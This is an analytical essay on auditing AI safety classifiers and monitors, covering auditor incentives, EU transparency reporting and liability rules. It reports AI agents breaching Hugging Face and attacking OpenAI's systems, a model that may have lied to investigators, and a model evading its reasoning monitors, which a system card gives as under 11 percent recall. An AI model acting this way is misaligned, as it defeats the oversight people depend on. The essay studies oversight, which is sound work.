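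Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the industrial state of Gujarat in western India. Since 1996, many polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports.

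The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. To check the reports, the researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulate matter (soot and dust), 7 percent of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59 percent of the engineers'. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

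The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the job properly. Engineers re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

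False reports of compliance fell from 29 percent of readings to roughly 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from choosing more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at these plants was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points,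 which could easily be chance. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report could have led to harsh penalties.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. The researchers also argue that each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Auditors could still win business by being known for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, an auditor would have good reason to invent the readings.

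### Moving the remedy to classifiers

An overseer could apply all of this to safety classifiers by assigning auditors to operators at random, paying the auditors from a levy on the industry, and having a second team re-judge a fifth of the cases. In the opening example, a 20 percent chance of a re-check that would expose the false report raises the average cost of dishonesty from $40,000 to $400,000, four times the cost of honesty.

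Re-checks might work even better here than in Gujarat. The engineers' readings there could differ from an honest auditor's because a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But a stored advertisement doesn't change, so if two teams judge the same one differently, the disagreement must come from the teams.

However, the auditors in Gujarat used standard instruments to compare a measurement with a legal limit, whereas people who review advertisements or conversations often disagree honestly about what counts as a violation. If their pay depends on matching a second team, they may try to guess that team's labels. An overseer could reduce this problem by basing pay mainly on clear cases, including planted violations whose correct labels it already knows.

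Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Far fewer organisations could examine how an AI company monitors its agents, and with few companies to audit, they would keep being assigned to the same ones. A single fixed fee would also suit these audits badly, since auditing a small chatbot company takes much less work than auditing Meta.

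Finally, Gujarat's regulator was willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, it cut off electricity or water to about 10 percent of the plants. An accurate report on an AI developer would probably have less effect if the worst consequence were California's $1 million fine.

### When there is little left to find

An auditor that doesn't depend on the operator may still check less once audits reduce violations. Suppose an overseer pays auditors $1,000 for each violation they find, and each check costs them $50. Auditors profit only if more than 5 percent of cases are violations. If the audits deter enough violations to reduce that share to 2 percent, auditors lose an average of $30 per check, so they stop checking. Operators eventually notice, and violations increase again.

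Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this as a game between an agent that may misbehave and an auditor that may check it. They mean the agent and the auditor to be AI models, but they start from Becker's economics of crime, and the reasoning applies to companies too. In the simplest version, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when

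share of cases that are honest = (B − C) / (B + F)

share of cases the auditor checks = G / P.

B is the auditor's reward for a catch, C is the cost of a check, and F is what the auditor loses by checking a harmless case. G is the agent's gain from misbehaving, and P is its loss if caught. With B at 1,000, C at 50 and F at zero, the honest share is (1,000 − 50) / 1,000, or 95 percent.

The penalty P doesn't appear in the first formula. If lawmakers double it, the auditor checks half as often and 5 percent of cases are still violations. So a fine that makes detection worthwhile for an operator may achieve little in the long run if it also leads auditors to check less. Cheaper checks do reduce violations, which would fall to 0.5 percent if an AI labeller cut the cost of a check from $50 to $5.

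Behaviour doesn't naturally settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the rewards continually. They tried this while training two AI models, one to write code and one to check it. It reduced false answers by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternative they tested. A regulator couldn't change its rules nearly so often, but it could review an auditor's pay every year.

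### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

Bounties have another weakness when an auditor must invest before it can find anything. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection, and the companies see its decision before choosing how safely to behave.

Suppose good detection costs a regulator $1 million a year, and the government pays the regulator only for catches. If investing in detection persuades every company to behave safely, the regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million. A regulator that foresees this won't invest, and the companies will then take more risks.

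Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives". The government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose the fee is $3 million. A careful regulator spends $1 million, deters the companies from unsafe behaviour and keeps $2 million. A careless one spends nothing but loses the fee if the government discovers what it missed. If the chance of discovery is one half, the careless regulator expects $1.5 million. Careful work is more profitable whenever that chance is above one third.

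The government therefore needs its own way to find what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues also warn against paying regulators too generously, because they may then slow down companies that pose little risk.

Planted violations let an overseer check the auditor even when there are hardly any real ones. Suppose the overseer hides five among 1,000 ordinary cases. It pays the auditor $60,000 for the job, minus $12,000 for each planted violation the auditor misses. Checking every case at $50 each costs about $50,000 and leaves a profit of about $10,000. Checking only half saves about $25,000 but loses an average of $30,000 in deductions. The auditor therefore earns the most by checking everything, however rare real violations are.

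The overseer must disguise the planted cases and penalise false alarms, as when testing an operator. A bounty could motivate the same effort, but at $1,000 a catch the overseer would have to plant about 50 violations to make the work worthwhile for the auditor.

### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that an auditor can depend on a company without taking a fee. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and the agents' later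 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI was quite generous with access. It had planned for the investigators to work on its premises for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. It first gave them about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later gave them a set of nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

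Wijk and colleagues then tested whether this larger collection was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Other auditors could use this method to check whether an operator handed over only its most flattering records.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved in the attack. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically accepted the misbehaving agents' view of events, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. An auditor with another company's model could at least have compared the two models' conclusions.

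OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important that the report did not acknowledge, and they wrote that OpenAI had not.

In an unusually candid footnote, they admit they worried that a critical report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders again. The worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, so the pressure can't have been overwhelming. Still, an organisation that needs a company's permission for its next investigation has a reason to be tactful, much like one that needs next year's fee. A legal right of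 access would make that permission unnecessary.

### Europe's yearly audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The platform chooses the auditor, but Article 37 restricts the choice. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

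The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt a plan for making them or explain why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, although it can remove confidential information from the public version.

These rules give the auditor much more authority than METR had at OpenAI, because the law sets the scope and the platform can't cancel the audit. But they leave the commercial relationship largely intact. Even when its fee can't depend on the result, an auditor can still hope to be hired again. Gujarat let an auditor work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and its auditors still produced false reports. The Act also doesn't require anyone to routinely repeat part of the auditor's work, as the engineers did with a fifth of the readings.

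The European Commission can investigate a platform itself, so it can occasionally check the auditors' work. Its provisional finding that Meta failed to assess the risk of scam advertisements concerns years in which Meta also had to undergo these audits. The Commission could compare that finding with the auditors' conclusions. If the auditors approved the same risk assessments, the Commission would have good reason to doubt their other work. If they objected, the problem would be that nobody acted on their reports.

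### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company is to adopt internal controls and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess them. A committee of the company's own board will evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding".

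According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That would be a poor test of a safety classifier, because the company may have intended a threshold at which the classifier misses most violations.

The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors and face no penalty if they don't (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

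Some commercial auditors are asking for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both would probably benefit from rules that favour established firms. But Gujarat's plants paid less for an audit than a proper one cost, so undercutting is a real danger.

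### A proposal for AI companies

In January 2026, before the accord, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI. Its contributors include staff of METR and of Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, so some of them might carry out such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety, a much wider scope than METR's investigators had at OpenAI.

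The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels impossible for now. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

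The proposal would protect auditors' independence by requiring disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The company being audited could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The proposal also includes a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

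| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Regulator | Engineers repeat 20 percent of readings |
| Investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | No fee, but OpenAI gave free credits | OpenAI, partly by agreement | Nobody |
| Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | Law | No routine re-checks |
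| White House accord | Company | Company | Standards due in January | Nobody yet |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard terms to prevent shopping | Undecided | Auditor can adjust it | An "auditor of auditors" |

The proposal is weakest on payment. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay the auditor but doesn't recommend one. A supervisory body could compensate for this if it repeated some of the auditors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If it only checked the auditors' qualifications and paperwork, it would be closer to Gujarat's old certification system, which failed.

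### Why operators want to choose

Operators have good reason to want a say in who audits them. An auditor of an AI company may see how it trains its models and where its security is weak, and a leak could help competitors or hackers. OpenAI let METR's investigators read more than 1,000 complete records of its agents' reasoning, which it might have refused to show an auditor it didn't know. An overseer could address the risk of leaks by approving a list of auditors in advance, with security checks and binding confidentiality terms, and then choosing from the list at random. The operator could reject an auditor that also worked for a competitor, but would have to tell the overseer why.

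Competence is a harder problem. An auditor who knows accounting but not AI might accept a planted test much cruder than real fraud, or waste weeks of the staff's time. If only two or three organisations can do the job properly, drawing one at random achieves little. They would also be re-checking each other's work and might tacitly agree to be lenient. Until more organisations are qualified, a government institute with its own technical staff would be a safer choice for the re-checks.

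Audits can also start sooner when operators choose their own auditors. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July 2026, and the investigators began work on site that evening. A public agency might have taken weeks to appoint someone, while memories faded and the company repaired the systems involved. After an emergency, the operator could pick anyone on the approved list and have the audit start at once, as long as it preserved the records. The overseer could then assign a second auditor at random to repeat part of the work.

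## Publishing thresholds and error rates

Regulators would need fewer audits if good operators published their error rates, because everyone could then assume the worst about operators that stayed silent. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose four operators have recall of 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent. If none of them publishes its figure, outsiders assume each has the average recall of 60 percent, so the best operator gains by publishing. Outsiders then know that the other three average 50 percent, so the operator at 70 percent also gains by publishing. The last two now average 40 percent, so the operator at 50 percent publishes too. The worst operator gains nothing by publishing, but outsiders can tell from its silence that its recall is the lowest.

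### Why silence may not give bad operators away

The argument depends on every operator knowing its own recall. An operator that has never sampled its unflagged cases doesn't know it, and one with a bad figure can pretend not to. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this stops disclosure partway. Suppose recall is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and three quarters of operators know theirs. Those that know it is above 33 percent will publish. Half of all operators stay silent. Half of these don't know their recall, which averages 50 percent, and the rest are hiding figures that average 17 percent. Outsiders therefore estimate recall at 33 percent for every silent operator, including one that knows its recall is 5 percent.

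In Dye's model, chance determines who has the information. A real operator can choose not to measure its classifier's recall, and a disclosure law can encourage that choice. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite explained why in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). If disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so sellers test and publish. If the law makes sellers publish every result, buyers conclude that a silent seller has not tested, so some sellers will prefer not to test. An overseer therefore has to require operators to measure recall as well as publish it.

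Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers can stay silent but can't lie. If outsiders can't check recall, an operator whose classifier has 30 percent recall can report 90 percent, or choose a definition of recall that produces 90 percent.

Finally, outsiders have to notice when the operator doesn't publish and count that against it. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players with poor results often withheld them, and players who received no report overestimated the results on average.

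Facebook seems to have faced few consequences for not publishing its recall and precision. In 2019, a group of independent experts it had commissioned advised it to publish both. Davy recounts in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Facebook gave a non-committal reply and argued that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. Meta began publishing its worldwide precision only in 2025.

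### Two operators with the same threshold

A threshold is easier to publish than recall, but it reveals much less about how many violations a classifier catches. Two operators could each receive 1,000 violations and act on scores above 0.9, yet one could catch 700 and the other 150 because they scale their scores differently.

The two classifiers could even rank every case in the same order. Suppose the second operator raises the first one's scores to the tenth power. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.60, and only cases that originally scored above about 0.99 still exceed 0.9. If 700 violations originally scored above 0.9 but only 150 scored above 0.99, the second operator misses 550 violations that the first one catches. An operator that had promised to keep its threshold at 0.9 could make this change without breaking its promise.

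Requiring calibrated scores would prevent this trick and let outsiders estimate how the operator weighs misses against wrongful removals. But a calibrated classifier can still have very low recall. If 1 percent of advertisements are fraudulent, a classifier that gives every advertisement a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated and catches nothing at a threshold of 0.9.

Disclosing precision as well might make the second operator look better than the first. If the second operator flags 152 cases and 150 of them are correct, its precision is 99 percent. The first operator might flag 737 cases to catch its 700, for a precision of 95 percent.

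### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose the second operator receives a million advertisements a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent. A useful disclosure might look like this.

| Item | Example | What it tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and sampling method | 15 percent (probably between 12 and 18), from a random sample of 100,000 unflagged advertisements | How much fraud gets through |
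| Precision | 99 percent | Whether the operator blocks many honest advertisers |
| Base rate | 0.1 percent | How many frauds the percentages represent |
| Coverage | Software scores 80 percent of advertisements | How much a better classifier could achieve |
| Action at each score | Above 0.9, removal; from 0.6 to 0.9, a warning to viewers; below 0.6, nothing | Whether a flag stops the fraud |
| Log of threshold changes | 3 March: from 0.85 to 0.9, which cut recall from 22 to 15 percent | When the operator became more lenient |

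An operator should measure recall across all advertisements, including those the software never scores. Otherwise it could raise recall by scoring only the easy cases. The operator should also state its definition of fraud, since Meta's rules excluded most of the scams that police in Singapore sent the company.

The log would be particularly useful to someone investigating an operator's motives. An operator might raise its threshold because a new classifier was blocking too many honest customers. If it raised the threshold in the last week of every quarter, revenue would be a more likely explanation.

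### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report these separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

At first, platforms could choose their own indicators. Meta (2025) reported that it had restored 4.1 percent of the material automatically removed from Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, a share it called the "automation overturn rate". Meta acknowledged that the rate was only a rough guide to accuracy, because some mistaken removals are never reversed and some restored material had been removed correctly. The rate also excludes everything the software failed to remove.

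*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common reporting template, which applied from July 2025. Platforms must now report each classifier's accuracy, precision and recall, and describe how they calculated these figures. They must also give some measure of how much illegal or rule-breaking material users see. The template requires a general description of the software's settings, but not the thresholds or the dates they changed.

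The request for recall "for automatically removed content" is seriously flawed because removed content contains no misses, so each platform has to decide which other cases to count.

### What eight platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. All eight platforms in the study gave a figure for recall. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other three.

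| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
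| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The calculation assumes that a platform's three figures describe the same cases. For every 1,000 violations, TikTok's software caught 938 and missed 62. Its precision of 97.6 percent means that it also flagged about 23 harmless items, for a total of about 85 mistakes per 1,000 violations. Its accuracy of 91.8 percent means 82 mistakes per 1,000 cases, so about 960 of every 1,000 cases must be violations.

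It is hard to believe that 96 percent of TikTok posts break the rules, so nearly everything the company counted was probably a violation it already knew about. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* supports this conclusion, reporting that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review and that 97.6 percent of those decisions proved accurate. These figures match TikTok's recall and precision. Its "recall" therefore seems to be the share of known violations that software handled alone, so violations that nobody found would not lower it.

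Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's figures for users' content imply far fewer violations, as one would expect if the platforms counted ordinary posts. These three also have the lowest recall, so ranking platforms by recall might penalize the ones that measured it more honestly. YouTube's recall of 0.15 percent still needs an explanation. At face value, its software misses almost all violations, and a classifier that flagged nothing would have had about the same accuracy.

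Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same cases. With precision of 94 percent and recall of 95 percent, accuracy can't be lower than about 90 percent, but Snapchat reported 84 percent. It may have averaged results across several classifiers or countries.

The reports have other gaps. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. Platforms must also enter each moderation decision in a public EU database, whose totals should match their reports. The totals for Facebook and Instagram nearly matched. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but entered only about 170,000 in the database.

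Davy argued that the Act requires the wrong numbers, and thought recall was unlikely to appear in the basic reports. Because of the template, the reports now include recall, which years of expert advice had not achieved. But the figures will be comparable only if the Commission also specifies which cases platforms must count. The simplest rule would be to base recall on a random sample of everything users post.

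Platforms still omit recall elsewhere. The overview of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives worldwide precision of about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram. It also estimates how often users see some kinds of violation, such as nudity and sexual activity that broke the rules, which made up 0.07 to 0.08 percent of views on Facebook. These estimates are a useful measure of what got through, but they don't show how much Meta stopped.

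*Union européenne* (2026), the EU transparency page of Snapchat's owner, Snap, reports that software scanning for child abuse images flagged 189,057 items in 2025, which led to 61,774 enforcement actions. Snap reversed 8.26 percent of the actions that users appealed. Like Meta's old overturn rate, this figure reflects wrongful enforcement but not images the software missed.

### Error rates from AI developers

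The Digital Services Act's reporting duty applies to moderation of users' content, so it doesn't cover a monitor that watches a developer's own agents. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that some features of Claude.ai also fall outside the Act, and that the EU's templates don't always suit such a service. The report's overview describes the company's classifiers in general terms, and the figures are in separate files.

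Anthropic (2026) states on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals amount to 11 percent of appeals but only 0.4 percent of bans. Neither percentage measures how many dangerous users Anthropic failed to ban.

When developers release a new model, they also publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of how the model responds to dangerous requests and to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick it into helping. OpenAI ran its main tests of both without the classifiers that surround the model in normal use, so the results describe the model's own responses but not how much those classifiers miss.

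The card discloses more about monitors. It says that Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. The news site Forkast reports that under this instruction, a monitor that read only the reasoning had recall below 11 percent. Outsiders need unflattering figures like this one, but recall could be much higher in ordinary use, when the model hasn't been told to evade monitors.

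These findings make another of the card's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 percent of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so the improvement may well be real. A reader would need the monitor's recall for each model on ordinary tasks to tell how large it is.

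OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Developers could publish a similar card for every important classifier and monitor, with the six items in the example disclosure.

### Would disclosure help offenders?

Operators can object that publishing thresholds and error rates would help offenders evade detection. This objection is strongest when the threshold is an amount that offenders control. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long split their deposits to stay below that limit. Congress had to make such splitting a separate crime. A score threshold is less useful to a fraudster who can't see the scores. But even without a published threshold, someone with many accounts can submit slightly different advertisements and learn which ones get through.

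Publishing a classifier's overall recall does little to help fraudsters. A fraudster who reads that Facebook catches 52 percent of violations doesn't learn how to evade detection. Publishing which activity a system checks is more dangerous. If TD Bank had announced that its software ignored domestic electronic transfers, launderers would have known which payments to use. Publishing recall for each language is harder to judge, because it could lead fraudsters to the language in which the classifier is weakest but would also let speakers of that language see how poorly the platform protects them.

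An operator could file the sensitive details confidentially with a regulator. Offenders would not see them unless the filing leaked, but customers and journalists could not use them to apply pressure, so much would depend on how closely the regulator read the filing. TD Bank told a regulator that it was monitoring Zelle payments when its rules could flag almost none of them.

Publishing after a delay keeps some public pressure on the operator. The largest platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act already appear up to eight months after the events they cover. If an operator often retrains its classifier, last year's threshold is of little use to fraudsters but can still show that the operator became more lenient before a busy shopping season. Delay works less well for gaps in coverage, because they can stay open for years.

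Publishing ranges also protects some information, but it weakens the incentive to improve. If an operator reports only that its recall is between 40 and 60 percent, outsiders won't notice a fall from 59 to 41, and the operator has little reason to improve from 45 to 55. Ranges are more reasonable for rare violations, where an exact figure would be unreliable anyway.

An operator could also commit to its figures before releasing them by sending the overseer a cryptographic fingerprint of its threshold log each month. It could not then secretly rewrite the log before publishing it a year later.

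The evasion objection therefore justifies withholding some details but not error rates in general. Operators could immediately publish recall, precision, the base rate and the percentage of cases they cover. They could file exact thresholds and gaps confidentially, with a fingerprint, and release the old thresholds after a year.

### Lobbying over the numbers

Operators have a reason to influence any number that regulators use to judge them, though sometimes they hardly need to try. Davy found that the Commission's 2020 consultation asked companies which figures their voluntary reports contained, and that the list closely resembled the one in the final law. The law ended up largely requiring what the companies already published. Facebook had recommended other ways of choosing measures, so this looks more like inertia than successful lobbying.

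A regulator that wants to set a threshold itself depends on the operator for data. Suppose it proposes lowering the threshold in the opening example from 0.95 to 0.5. The operator can truthfully warn that this would block another 190 honest advertisers, without mentioning that it would also stop another 400 frauds. The regulator should therefore ask for both numbers at several thresholds before it negotiates. It would also do better to require a minimum recall than a particular threshold, because an operator could satisfy a threshold rule by rescaling its scores.

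Burnat and Davidson proposed a rule that gives every version of a video the highest risk score in its group. To apply it, the auditor has to decide how sure it must be that two versions are equivalent before grouping them. Burnat and Davidson prove that a stricter standard can never raise a version's score and may lower it, because it splits groups into smaller ones. A platform could therefore get a better score by asking for more rigorous evidence, without changing anything it shows to users. Burnat and Davidson do not model this bargaining, but they recommend that auditors also publish the results under at least one stricter standard, which would show how much the platform could gain from the change.

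## Liability for harm the classifier missed

An operator would worry more about published error rates if victims could use them to win compensation in court. The liability rule determines whether they can. Under immunity, the operator never pays for a miss. Under a knowledge rule, it pays only if it knew about a violation and failed to act. Under negligence, it pays if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for every miss that a victim can trace to it, however careful it was.

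### What each rule does to detection

Suppose fraudsters place 1,000 advertisements a year on a platform, and each does $9,000 of harm if it runs. The operator can choose between three levels of detection. (To keep the sums short, ignore the revenue from the fraudsters.)

| Recall | Yearly cost of detection | Harm from missed frauds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.5 million | $5.4 million | $5.9 million |
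| 80% | $2 million | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| 95% | $6 million | $0.45 million | $6.45 million |

Recall of 80 percent is best for society because it minimizes the combined cost of detection and harm. An operator immune from liability considers only the cost of detection and stops at 40 percent. Under a knowledge rule, the operator also stops at 40 percent but must remove the frauds that victims report. A strictly liable operator pays for both detection and harm, so it chooses 80 percent. If negligence law requires 80 percent, the operator complies because complying costs it $2 million and staying at 40 percent would cost it $5.9 million.

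| Rule | Threshold for removing an account | Spending on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Removes nobody, unless misses drive users away | As little as users and advertisers will accept |
| Knowledge | Near certainty, or a specific complaint | The same, since finding more violations creates more duties |
| Negligence | Whatever a court would accept | Enough to meet the court's standard |
| Strict liability | 0.111 in the earlier example of a $1,000 account and $9,000 of harm | Until more detection would cost more than the harm it prevents |

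Victims can't trace every miss to the operator, and this weakens strict liability sooner than negligence. If they trace only a third of misses, a strictly liable operator expects to pay $2.3 million in total at 40 percent recall and $2.6 million at 80 percent, so it chooses 40 percent. Under negligence, the operator owes no damages at 80 percent recall and pays only the $2 million needed to reach it, which is less than the $2.3 million it would expect to pay at 40 percent.

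### What a court needs to know

That advantage disappears if the court can't tell whether the operator was careful. Lefouili and Madio (2022) point out in *The economics of platform liability* that under a negligence rule, someone has to define reasonable care and the victim has to prove that the firm fell short of it.

For a safety classifier, the standard must include both recall and coverage. If the operator has never sampled its unflagged cases, its records won't show most of its misses, and a victim who lost $9,000 can't afford to do the sampling. American judges can punish a company for destroying evidence, but those penalties don't apply to a company that never measured its misses, because it destroyed no evidence.

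The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, has a partial remedy. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court could similarly presume that a classifier had poor recall if its operator has no random sample of unflagged cases. But the directive covers only certain harms to individuals, such as injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help someone who lost money to a fraudulent advertisement.

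Under the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an AI developer couldn't defend an unmonitored test merely by showing that its competitors didn't monitor theirs. In that American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

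A standard that is too low may do more damage than one that is far too high. If a court in the example required only 40 percent recall, the operator would stop there. If it required 95 percent, the operator would stay at 80 percent and pay for the harm, because that would cost $3.8 million and complying would cost $6 million.

Strict liability avoids these difficulties because the court doesn't have to judge how careful the operator was. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, expect it to produce more lawsuits but simpler ones. They would reserve it for cases where serious harm is likely even with reasonable care, as American law does for blasting with explosives. They think negligence could work well enough for most harm on platforms.

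### When the wrongdoer can't pay

The fraudster is the obvious defendant, though so far we have considered only the operator. Hua and Spier ask when it is worthwhile to make the platform pay too. In their model, the platform can raise its price as well as invest in detection.

Suppose a safe advertiser gains $1,000 from using the platform and harms nobody, while a harmful one gains $3,000 and does $9,000 of harm. One advertiser in ten is harmful. If harmful advertisers had to pay for all the harm they did, each would lose $6,000 by using the platform, so they would stay away and the platform would not need to be liable.

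If harmful advertisers expect to pay only $2,050, because victims rarely recover all their losses, joining is worth $950 to them. The platform could charge $1,000 and attract only safe advertisers, but it earns more by charging $950 and attracting everyone. If the platform also had to pay more than $500 for each harmful advertiser, it would charge $1,000, which would keep them out without any need to detect them.

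Raising the price doesn't screen out harmful advertisers if they can't pay any damages, perhaps because they are penniless or abroad. They would pay up to $3,000 to join, so any price that deterred them would drive away the safe advertisers first. A developer selling access to an AI model with strong hacking abilities may have the same problem, since criminals could value it more than honest customers do. Only detection helps in this situation, which is where platform liability matters most.

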